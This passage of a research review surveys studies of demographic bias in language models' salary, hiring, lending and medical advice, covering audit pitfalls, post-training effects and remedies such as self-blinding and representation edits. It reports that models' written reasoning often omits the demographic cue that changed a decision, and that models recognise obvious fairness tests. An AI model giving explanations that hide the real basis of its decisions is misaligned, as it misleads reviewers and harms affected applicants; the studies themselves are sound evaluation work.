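Audits reach different verdicts partly because models often don't connect a cue with the group it is meant to signal. Tonneau and colleagues showed each model the same prompts again and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

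| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names (range over three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (range over two collections) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

An audit that uses names and finds no racial gap may have used a signal that the model barely registers. Recognition also depends on the list of names. GPT-5.2 recognised the names on one list, which includes Jamarion and Lakendra, about four times as often as those on another, which includes Jerome and Monique.

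The researchers then used a regression to find out what predicts the answers:

$$y_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta\,\text{InferredBlack}_{ij} + \gamma\,\text{CuedBlack}_{ij} + \delta\,\text{Grade}_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the answer to version $j$ of base prompt $i$, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything that the versions share, such as the job and the city. InferredBlack is 1 if the model took the user to be Black, and CuedBlack is 1 if the cue was meant to signal a Black user. In both cases the comparison is with White. Grade is the Flesch–Kincaid level, which estimates from the length of words and sentences how many years of schooling a reader needs. For salaries, the results were:

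| Model | User inferred to be Black | User cued as Black | One extra grade of reading level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |

The race that a model infers predicts its answer better than the race the cue was meant to signal. In this experiment, the models recommended slightly more when they inferred that the user was Black. Inferred race was a significant predictor in seven of the nine combinations of model and advice, and reading level was significant in all nine. A higher reading level lowered the salaries recommended by GPT-5.2 and raised those recommended by the other two models. Adding an earlier conversation raises the reading level by about five grades, which corresponds to roughly $1,300 less from GPT-5.2 and $2,000 more from OLMo 2, whoever the user is.

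The regression doesn't prove that the models first infer a user's race and then adjust the salary. The models recognised Black users far more often when the prompt stated their race than when it only hinted at it, so the inferred race partly reflects how strong the cue was. Some of the effect may therefore come from the kind of cue, which the regression doesn't include. The predictors also explain only about 0.1% of the variation in Llama's salary figures between versions of the same prompt.

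A model can treat a group's language differently without identifying the group. OLMo 2 never identified a dialect user as Black, yet it gave these users salaries 8% lower. The dialect versions were 0.65 grades easier to read, which at $400 per grade would account for only about $260, so something else about the wording must be responsible.

### The subject of an earlier conversation

To study the effect of earlier conversations more closely, Neplenbroek and colleagues added a question about salary or another important matter to the end of about 34,500 real conversations from two collections. They then compared the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each conversation's salary figure is an average over 50 questions.

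Many of the differences between groups were statistically significant but small. Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Two individual conversations could lead to salaries up to $20,000 apart.

The topic of the earlier conversation was usually the best predictor of the answer. People who had been talking about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and people who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. None of this should matter, because the salary question states the job, the city and the person's experience.

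A direct comparison of pairs of users puts the size of the topic effect in perspective. These are the average differences between two users' salary recommendations from Gemma:

| | Same demographic group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Discussing a different topic adds about $180 to the typical difference between two people, and belonging to a different group adds at most $14. Most of the difference is present even when both people belong to the same group and discuss the same topic. The 22 topic categories in this collection are broad, so one conversation about travel could be about a palace hotel and another about a hostel.

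Topics can also create gaps between groups, because groups talk about different things. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues call topic a proxy for demographics, but adding topics to their regressions reduced the estimated influence of demographic features by only about 14%.

This explanation fits the two collections. Participants in the first mostly started from an opening prompt that the organisers gave them, while those in the second wrote their own. For the characteristics recorded in both, groups differed significantly in 28% of the tests on the first collection and 48% of those on the second.

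An auditor therefore has to decide whether to count topic as part of the demographic cue. In Kusner and colleagues' insurance example, an insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges a racial group whose members are more likely to drive them, even though it doesn't use race. Topic can work the same way. Giving both groups the same conversation removes any gap that comes from topic, which shows whether the model reacts to the group itself. Using conversations that members of each group really had keeps that gap and shows what they would receive.

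### Rating people one at a time or side by side

The task used in an audit can matter as much as the demographic cue. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and added names to signal race and gender, making 600 versions. Fourteen models rated individual appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among them.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind White claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, although the confidence interval just includes zero, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. So the same models favoured Asian claimants in the ratings and disadvantaged them in the rankings, by very small amounts in both.

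When the appeals in a prompt were identical except for the names, most models gave everyone the same amount of money. Equal splits became rare when the appeals also described different situations, which made the test less obvious. The average absolute gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121, and between genders from $25 to $102. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias.

That may be right, but the dollar figures are weak evidence for it. An equal split has a gap of zero, whereas uneven splits add noise to the average of absolute gaps. None of Lukk's seven kinds of prompt was a placebo in which all the names came from the same group, so there is no way to tell how much of the $121 is related to race.

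Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put Lukk's 40 names on 12 applications or patient records in each field, and sent 40,726 requests to GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and a large Qwen 3.5 model. The models rated single cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four cases at a time. The 36 planned contrasts compared Black, Hispanic and Asian people with White people, and women with men, in every combination of field and format.

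None of the 36 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but the results are compatible with a small preference for Black applicants in ratings, about half the size of the one that Lukk found. In lending, Black applicants scored 0.045 points higher than White applicants, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, above the corrected threshold of 0.0014. In hiring, they scored 0.047 points higher, and the interval barely excluded zero.

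### What the null result excludes

Vohra and Ravikiran's main test, chosen in advance, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changed from ratings to rankings. The result was inconclusive. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.15 to +0.17, wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

Their equivalence tests are more informative. For the margins, they took the gaps that Lukk had published.

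| Black and White job applicants | Estimated gap | Largest gap the data allow | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.047 points | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| Rankings | 0.008 places | 0.052 | 0.067 |

The first row narrowly rules out a rating advantage as large as the one in the charity appeals, and the lending and triage results rule it out more clearly. The ranking result applies only to hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, two to three and a half times the margin.

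The second row has two further limits. The researchers decided to add 600 more sets of applicants after seeing that the first 150 gave too wide an interval. The row also compares Black and White applicants, although the margin comes from the penalty that Lukk found for Asian claimants, so it doesn't directly rule out that penalty in hiring.

The models could give tied ranks, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model has to put equally good applicants in order. All the cues were names, and Vohra and Ravikiran didn't check how well the models recognised them. Four of the five models ran without reasoning. When the researchers turned reasoning on for two of those four, the rating advantage the models gave Black job applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but this was a small exploratory test.

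The five models also rated and ranked Lukk's original charity appeals. Black claimants again did better in ratings and Asian claimants worse in rankings, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may come from something about charity appeals or from Lukk's models being mostly older, and this rerun was too small to separate the two explanations.

### List position and recognisable tests

The first applicant in a list ranked 0.11 places better than the others, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The difference between these two figures is uncertain, so the effect of position may not be larger than every demographic effect. But an auditor who always listed the White applicant first could easily mistake the advantage of being listed first for racial bias.

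Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe a similar problem in earlier audits of Jev, the commercial model that abstained on nearly all ambiguous questions, and of related models that choose from a fixed set of answers. One audit found that changing a pronoun shifted 1% to 18% of judgments about people in various occupations. Another found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, and traced this to a preference for the first option and the frequent choice of "don't know". When a third removed the "don't know" option, confident stereotyped answers replaced the abstentions. Audits can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model depending on whether they include that option.

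Models also recognise obvious tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the request contained the same application under four names from different racial groups, the models always picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of purposes. Asked to describe the purpose in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias 89% of the time.

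When the four applications also differed in quality, the models picked the fairness option 70% of the time, but they picked it 74% of the time for placebo lists, in which all the names came from the same group. When they answered in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised tests fairness tests. The list of options evidently suggested the answer, so a high recognition rate on a multiple-choice question is weak evidence that the models recognized the test.

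Models gave equal ranks every time the applications were identical except for race, but also every time they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The equal ranks across race therefore don't show that models hide their preferences when they notice a test. Lukk argued that equal splitting is specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally between people whose need had different causes. But the cause of someone's need is arguably relevant to how much help they should get, and a hobby isn't. The simplest explanation is that models treat people equally when nothing relevant separates them, as a fair judge would.

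A tie in an obvious test is therefore poor evidence of concealed bias. It's also poor evidence of fairness in practice, because real applicants have different strengths, and a preference might appear only when the model has to weigh those strengths against each other.

### When the prompts differ in more than the group

Prompts meant to be counterfactual pairs sometimes differ in more than the demographic descriptor. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, checked a widely used dataset that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2023. Its 9,450 prompts combine 70 decisions about a person with three genders, five racial groups and nine ages. In each, a model must answer yes or no, for example on whether the person should get a scholarship or a kidney transplant. A language model wrote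 the versions, and it also changed other parts of the text.

One scenario, about joining the army, describes 60-year-old recruits differently depending on their race and gender. The White woman is "elderly", while the Black and Hispanic women are "young". Among the men, the Black recruit is "elderly" and the Asian one "not traditionally young". If a model approves the Black woman and rejects the White woman, the reason could be race or the word "elderly". Christian and Mazor sorted all the prompts into groups of five that should have differed only in race. After they removed the racial term and corrected for "a" and "an", the prompts in 91.5% of the groups still differed in wording.

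The dataset also has 1,386 spelling mistakes, and some cluster in particular versions. In a scenario about a film award, the version with a 30-year-old White man has no typing errors, while the one with a Native American woman of the same age has five. The pronouns change partway through roughly a quarter of the prompts about women and 22% of those about men, but almost never in those about non-binary people. Other problems affect whole scenarios. In two, "yes" is bad for the person, as when the question is whether to suspend their account. One scenario describes a retired schoolteacher who is 20 years old in the youngest version.

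The errors don't consistently favour one group, so they could have either created a gap in earlier results or hidden one. An audit that uses these prompts measures the habits of the model that wrote them as well as those of the model being tested.

To fix the bad templates, Christian and Mazor wrote each scenario once, with slots for race, gender, pronouns and verb forms, and had a program fill them in. A researcher can read 70 templates in under two hours, but could not read 9,450 prompts in that time. Christian and Mazor also dropped five scenarios and left out age, because many of the ages made no sense. With the clean versions, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model still gave systematically more favourable answers for some groups than others, so bad templates weren't the only source of such gaps.

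Even with correct templates, an audit can mislead if it assigns names to applications unevenly. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether rewording the instructions changed their results. One new wording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, far more than any effect in the main study. The cause was the schedule for assigning names, which ran in a cycle that lined up with the order of the applications, so some applications never received names from some groups. The applications with Black names happened to be weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01.

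### A job title as a comparison

Demographic gaps are easier to judge when compared with the effect of another small edit to the prompt. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested the effect of changing a job title. They used official records of positions that American employers wanted to fill with foreign workers to match 495 jobs with AI-related titles to 495 others with the same occupation code, state, industry, year and wage level. Eleven models then estimated each job's salary under both titles, with the other details unchanged.

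The AI-related title raised the estimate by 10.2% on average (interval 9.0% to 11.4%). In the records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches, so the models exaggerated the difference. Dividing 1.102 by 1.027 gives an excess of about 7.3%.

Unlike race, a job title is a legitimate reason for a different salary, so changing it isn't a placebo. But the change shows how far a few words can move an open estimate. The full 10.2% difference is larger than any gap between Black and White users in Tonneau and colleagues' salary prompts, and the 7.3% excess is about four times GPT-5.2's largest gap. This also gives auditors a reason to keep job titles constant. If an audit of real résumés compared men and women with slightly different titles, the titles alone could produce a gap of several thousand dollars.

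### Whether the rating and salary results conflict

Vohra and Ravikiran found no gender difference in ratings, decisions or rankings that survived correction. Born and colleagues found that four models all recommended higher salaries for men. Both studies date from autumn 2026 and used names, but Born and colleagues also used pronouns.

Low sensitivity doesn't explain the disagreement. Vohra and Ravikiran could detect gaps as small as about 0.05 standard deviations in their hiring ratings, and the salary gaps were between 0.14 and 0.56. The two scales aren't fully comparable, because the standard deviation of the ratings includes the differences between strong and weak applicants. Still, a rating gap near 0.56 would have been obvious.

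Weak cues don't explain all the null results on ratings either. Young and Matthews tested pain ratings using both names and descriptors, and models recognise descriptors easily. In their larger set of cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale. The few differences that remained significant after correction within a single model favoured Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more. The reference patient, a White man, received the higher opioid dose in 6% of replies from one configuration and 93% from another, though differences in software and prompt format could explain some of that gap.

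The task is a better explanation, because the same models can behave differently when only the task changes. When asked about qualifications and pay for the same résumés, the older models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested mostly rated women as better qualified but offered them less pay. Sorokovikova and colleagues found that personas had almost no effect on exam answers but often changed salary advice, even in fields chosen to match the exam subjects. The task wasn't the only difference in that study, though, because the identity was assigned to the model in the exam and to the user in the salary request.

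A slight preference is also less likely to show up in a rating than in a salary. On a scale from 1 to 5, it may be too small to turn a 3 into a 4, but it can move a salary by $1,000. And an application contains most of what a model needs to rate it, while a salary also depends on what the model has learned about what different people earn.

Salary audits have found different gender gaps. In Tonneau and colleagues' prompts, GPT-5.2's average recommendation for women was between 0.1% lower and 0.7% higher than for men, depending on the cue. Born and colleagues' gaps all favoured men and would range from about 1% to more than 10% of a $150,000 salary. Born and colleagues tested different models and jobs, and asked for a salary range and a ranking of benefits as well as a target. Nair and colleagues report even larger gaps, but these are absolute values that include noise, so they don't show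 which direction is typical.

The null result on ratings and the gaps in salaries can therefore both be correct. A company that uses a model to score applications can take some reassurance from Vohra and Ravikiran's results, but it can't tell from them whether the same model would suggest equal pay. The study's résumés and names are public, so an auditor could test this by sending them to the same five current models and asking for a salary instead of a rating.

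## Where the shifts come from and what reduces them

### Pay gaps and stereotypes in the training text

The most obvious explanation for the salary results is that language models learn from text people wrote, which reflects both real pay gaps and stereotypes. Born and colleagues found that models from four companies all recommended higher pay for men, and those models probably share much of their training text. Models can also exaggerate what they learn, as they did with the pay for AI-related job titles in Trabelsi and colleagues' experiment. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of these studies traced a gap to particular documents.

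If a model has learned that one group earns less, the effect should persist when the prompt changes slightly. Nair and colleagues compared how models ranked the Indian groups in English and in Hinglish. The order of urban and rural origins was fairly stable between the two languages, but the order of religions was less so.

They also checked whether changing the user's group changed which work records got the highest figures. A model that has only learned that Dalits earn less should lower the figure for every Dalit user, but still recommend a bigger raise after a good appraisal than after a bad one. For starting salaries and raises, most models ranked the records in almost the same order for every group. For counter-offers, the order often changed with the group, which unstable answers would explain better than a learned pay gap.

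### Guessing the group from a neutral question

A model might also make assumptions about a user who gives no hint of their identity. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, class, location and education. The right response was to decline. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost never did. Most models' guesses leaned heavily towards White, urban, well-off and educated writers, and usually towards men.

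The models were told to guess, so this doesn't show that models guess when they answer an ordinary question. To test that, Panda and colleagues compared three models' ordinary answers with their answers to users who stated their gender. The ordinary answer was slightly closer in meaning to the one for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 from the answer for men and 0.96 from the answer for women.

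This difference may also arise because the model comments on a user being a man when he asks about something it associates with women. Such a comment would move the reply away from the ordinary answer even if the model had assumed nothing about the unnamed user.

A male default also can't explain all the salary results. If GPT-4o treated every unnamed user as a man, stating "he/him" should not change its answer, but Geiger and colleagues found that it raised the recommended salary. The model's inference about the user matters more when the cue is a name or a dialect. In those cases, the race a model inferred predicted its answer better than the race the cue was meant to signal.

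### Sensitivity to any change in wording

Some shifts have little to do with demographic groups. In the medical questions that Yang and colleagues tested, rewording a sentence changed DeepSeek-R1's answers about as often as swapping the patient's gender did. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested newer models on shortlisting job applicants. Demographic edits changed GPT-6 Luna's shortlist about as much as rerunning the same prompt did, and they changed GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlist less than rerunning did. Neither model showed a significant demographic effect on scores or ranks.

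Sensitivity of this kind has no consistent direction, so it can't explain signed gaps like those in Born and colleagues' salary advice.

### Overcorrection in later training

Some consistent gaps are the opposite of what stereotypes would predict. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide from real résumés whether to interview applicants. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, which may have contributed to the gaps.

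In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model proposed features of an application that might matter, and another rewrote each application to strengthen or remove the feature. Among the effects that the models didn't cite in their written reasoning, all 22 for gender favoured women and all 21 for race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Many of these effects overlap, because the hiring test alone included six versions of the gender change. The hiring test also used only one job description, for a software engineer, so the result might differ for other jobs, such as nursing.

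Employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment favoured White names, so the opposite preference in models more likely comes from post-training than from imitating people alone. In post-training, a company turns a model that only continues text (a base model) into an assistant. This usually includes training against discrimination, which could overcorrect.

Comparing base models with post-trained ones is a direct way to test this. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) had nine base models and 20 post-trained ones choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations. A regression then estimated how much weight each characteristic had in the choice, with positive numbers favouring the group:

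| Characteristic | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.025 | 0.136 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.094 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.072 |
| Education | 0.021 | 0.133 |

After post-training, the advantage for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, but the weight on education grew more than sixfold, so gender and race mattered somewhat less relative to education. A base model may choose almost at random, and training that makes its choices depend on the candidates' attributes will tend to increase every weight, so the larger advantage is not necessarily a sign of overcorrection. The penalty for disability also doubled, whereas a general overcorrection in favour of disadvantaged groups should have reduced it.

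*Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports a similar regression for individual models, and the pattern is less uniform. These are the weights for six of them before and after post-training:

| Model | Black | Female | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.00 → −0.02 |
| Falcon H1 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.06 → 0.05 | −0.04 → −0.02 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.07 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.04 | −0.01 → −0.02 |
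| GLM 4 | 0.04 → 0.03 | 0.00 → 0.00 | −0.06 → −0.13 |
| Granite 4 | −0.06 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → −0.10 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.02 → 0.02 | −0.02 → −0.06 |

For race, this looks more like correction than overcorrection, because post-training moved the two clearly negative weights to about zero and didn't make any model's preference for Black candidates much stronger. The advantage for women grew in two models and shrank in two. The penalty for applicants over 40 grew in five of the six models. If post-training overcorrects, it seems to do so for race and gender, which get the most public attention, and not for age or disability.

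Some hiring studies find no significant gap. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender in any model it tested, and Vohra and Ravikiran found none that remained significant after correction.

Overcorrection also can't explain the lower salaries models give for women, or GPT-4 Turbo's higher mortgage rates for Black borrowers. Post-training may have made models more careful in hiring decisions but left their estimates of what people earn mostly unchanged. Running the same salary prompts on base and post-trained models would test this.

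### Writing out the working

On the comparison problems in MathComp, reasoning step by step greatly reduced the influence of words such as "more" and "less". Shafiei and colleagues found that this worked better when models reasoned freely than when they had to fill in a JSON form with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. With the form, models often did the arithmetic correctly but answered with the word the prompt had emphasised, even when it described the wrong person.

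Part of free reasoning's advantage may come from how the researchers collected the answers. After the model reasoned freely, a second model, GPT-4o mini, extracted the answer from its reasoning and could translate "Person A spends less" into the expected "more". Nothing corrected the answer field in the form. The researchers didn't try either format with demographic descriptors.

When Karvonen and Marks added a description of Meta's company culture to a hiring prompt, three commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in their yes-or-no answers. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

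In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on questions designed to elicit guesses based on gender stereotypes. The right answer was always that the question can't be answered from the information given. Reasoning raised Mistral 7B's share of right answers from 64% to 95% on one test set, but on another it lowered the share for QwQ, a model trained to reason, from 85% to 68%. Reasoning helped when the model wrote that it lacked information, the only type of reasoning associated with right answers.

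Pearman and colleagues also conclude that gender bias remains in the models' internal values, because a small classifier could predict from those values whether the answer would be stereotyped. This is weak evidence, because the internal values produce the answer and so should predict it whether or not the reasoning had reduced the bias.

### Whether the stated reasons mention the group

Reviewers may not be able to detect a descriptor's influence by reading a model's reasoning. Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a second model to look for mentions of race or gender as a reason in settings where three commercial models had significant gaps, and found none. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4, with its reasoning mode on, changed its decision when the demographic cue changed. The reasoning never mentioned the cue's influence in those cases either.

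Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same loan application twice, changing only one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one reply, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem. In the other, it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for members of minority religions, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the replies where the decision changed.

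Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors much more often than GPT-4.1. It brought up one race-related factor in 67.5% of its replies, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions Grok often called such factors irrelevant, so a mention doesn't show whether the factor influenced the decision. Training a model to reason didn't make it more open about the proposed factors. QwQ, which had that training, cited them at almost the same rate as a similar model without it.

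These results come from yes-or-no decisions, but there is little reason to expect models to explain salary figures more accurately. A model can justify $135,000 or $140,000 equally well by citing the same experience and location. Comparing the numbers from two prompts that differ only in the demographic descriptor is a better test of the descriptor's effect than reading the explanation for either number.

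### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Nair and colleagues added a request for a fair and unbiased response when they asked models about starting salaries. In English, the average gap for Sarvam 105B fell from 46.8% to 34.9%. The gap also shrank for most other models, but it barely changed for DeepSeek V3.2 and grew for GLM 5.1. In Hinglish, it grew only for GLM 5.1.

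These improvements are hard to interpret because the measure is an absolute gap, which includes noise. If the extra instruction made a model more likely to give the same round number every time, the gap would shrink even if the model's bias toward certain groups hadn't changed. A signed gap for each group, with and without the instruction, would distinguish a drop in noise from a drop in bias.

Christian and Mazor had a better baseline, which was the answer the same model gave when the prompt contained no race or gender at all. They used their 65 corrected scenarios and measured the log-odds of "yes". The table shows how far the answers were from the blind ones on average, whichever direction they moved:

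| Instruction | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Rewrite the case without them, then answer | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A shift of 1.34 turns a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%. The instructions mostly reduced the systematic differences between groups, but every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Both can happen because an instruction can raise the chance of "yes" for everyone. A lender might then treat Black and White applicants more equally but approve loans it would otherwise have refused.

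The averages also obscure cases where the bias reversed direction. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men by default. When told to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender, it favoured women by a wider margin. The model may have been adjusting for a bias without information about its size.

A fairness instruction that works in a simple test may fail in practice. Karvonen and Marks tested four instructions that kept the gaps close to zero in short, simple prompts. Under the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 points when the prompt included a company's name, location and culture. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but removing it made little difference in the commercial models.

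### Removing the cue

Removing a demographic descriptor from a prompt prevents that word from affecting the model's answer. If a program deletes "Black" and "White" from otherwise identical prompts, the prompts become the same, so any difference between the answers is noise.

But real applications differ in other ways. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured alumni of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those of Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but removing the names didn't make the applications equivalent. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) notes that word choice and writing style can also reveal gender to models that score CVs.

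Some of these proxies are hard to delete, because removing a dialect means rewriting everything the user said and removing the topic of an earlier conversation means discarding the conversation. A proxy can shift a model's numbers even if the model never identifies the group, as happened when OLMo 2 gave lower salary figures for users of African American English.

Blinding can even prevent a correction. In Kusner and colleagues' insurance example, the insurer must know the driver's race to avoid overcharging a group that tends to prefer red cars.

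In other cases, the demographic group belongs in the calculation. The 2021 equation for kidney function dropped race but kept sex, because women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine. For a 58-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL, it gives about 58 for a man and 44 for a woman. If a program removed the patient's sex from the prompt to prevent bias, the model would have to guess which result applies.

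### Consulting a copy that can't see the cue

Christian and Mazor let the model choose which details to remove from a case, whereas blinding normally requires someone to choose in advance. They gave it a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the model and returns the copy's answer. The model could describe the case without race or gender, get the copy's answer, and then answer the user. Rewriting the case within the same conversation would leave the original details in the text that the model processes.

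When the models could choose whether to use the tool, they used it inconsistently. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. Their redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to the copy, but when told to ignore them, it left gendered pronouns in a third of its calls, and Qwen left them in 78%. Sometimes a model omitted the question.

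In a second test, which gave the main result, the researchers supplied a correctly redacted call and the copy's "yes" or "no". Both models mostly accepted the copy's decision. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than when they had no instruction, and the significant differences between groups disappeared. Because the researchers supplied the redacted call, the test does not show that the models could reliably obtain a blind answer themselves.

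If a company can redact the case properly, it could use the copy's answer directly. Consulting the copy is more useful when the relevant details vary from case to case, or when the company wants a record of disagreements. In a separate test about personal disputes, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. A reviewer can see in the log when the model overrides the copy, but might not be able to tell from a chain of thought.

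The method needs at least one extra call to the model, and the copy, like any other blinded model, may still infer a person's demographic group from details such as a college or dialect. The experiment covered two older models and yes-or-no decisions. The method should be easy to try with salaries, since the copy can return a dollar figure.

### Editing how a model represents race and gender

As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these vectors that distinguishes racial groups or genders. They ran prompts about each group through the model, averaged the vectors for each, and took the difference. After adjusting for how much each number normally varies and scaling the result to length 1, they had a direction $u$ for race and another for gender. The edit changes a vector $v$ to

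$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far the vector points in the demographic direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages were 3 and 1, the edit would set the value to 2 for every token, whoever the applicant was. The researchers applied this edit in every layer of the model.

In four open models, this edit reduced the hiring gaps to under 2.5 points in every setting and under 1 point in most. It also reduced the gaps between colleges, even though the researchers had derived the directions from other prompts. Those prompts came from the Anthropic dataset in which Christian and Mazor later found many unintended differences in wording, so it is encouraging that the edit worked on real résumés.

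The edit lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam questions by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. The experiment covered only interview decisions for Black and White men and women.

Later work suggests that such edits may leave demographic information in the model even when they change its output. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a simpler edit on Llama 2 7B that adds a fixed vector. The edit made the model prefer words for the other gender 92.6% of the time, but a classifier could still recover the original gender in 99.3% of cases. A more thorough edit lowered that to 63.3%, but it also reduced a classifier's accuracy in recovering the person's profession by 6.7 points.

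Removing race without affecting anything else is also hard. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) found an internal feature that helped predict whether a patient was Black but also responded to mentions of cocaine use and incarceration. Suppressing race-related features reduced bias in simple tasks but wasn't reliable for predicting risks from clinical notes. Cocaine use can affect a patient's heart, so an edit that hides it could make a risk estimate less accurate.

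### Calculating with code or a fixed formula

For a fixed-answer task, the model can set up the calculation and leave the arithmetic to a program. Shafiei and colleagues did this when they built MathComp. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's totals were sometimes wrong, but its equations were consistently accurate, so a script calculated the answers. For the cleaning problem, the model only has to write

$$8+\frac{8}{2}+2\times 8$$

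and the program returns 28, whether the cleaner is a man or a woman. The script can also compare the two totals, which prevents the mistake of describing the wrong person. The researchers used this to produce the answer key and didn't test it as a remedy. It wouldn't help if a descriptor led the model to write a different equation.

An employer could handle salaries in a similar way, with a pay range for each job and a fixed amount for each year of experience. Like a reference number in the prompt, this leaves the model less to decide. But the model may still have to decide whether three years of freelancing count as experience, and it might count them for some applicants and not for others. An audit should therefore compare the inputs the model extracts as well as the final figure.

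The formula also needs checking, because even a program that calculated the 2009 kidney equation without noise or arithmetic errors would have applied its race factor to every Black patient.

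## What the shifts mean for deployed systems

A deployed system can have a robustness problem, where an irrelevant word changes a calculation, or a fairness problem, where members of one group repeatedly get worse numbers, or both.

A homework app might normally get 2% of sums wrong, but 5% when the problem mentions anyone's religion. If the extra mistakes are equally common for Christians, Muslims and Hindus, the app is unreliable but treats the groups alike. A pay tool might suggest $140,000 to every man with a certain record and $137,000 to every woman with the same record. If its answers stayed the same on every rerun and when a hobby was mentioned, an engineer who checked only for stability would approve it despite the $3,000 gap.

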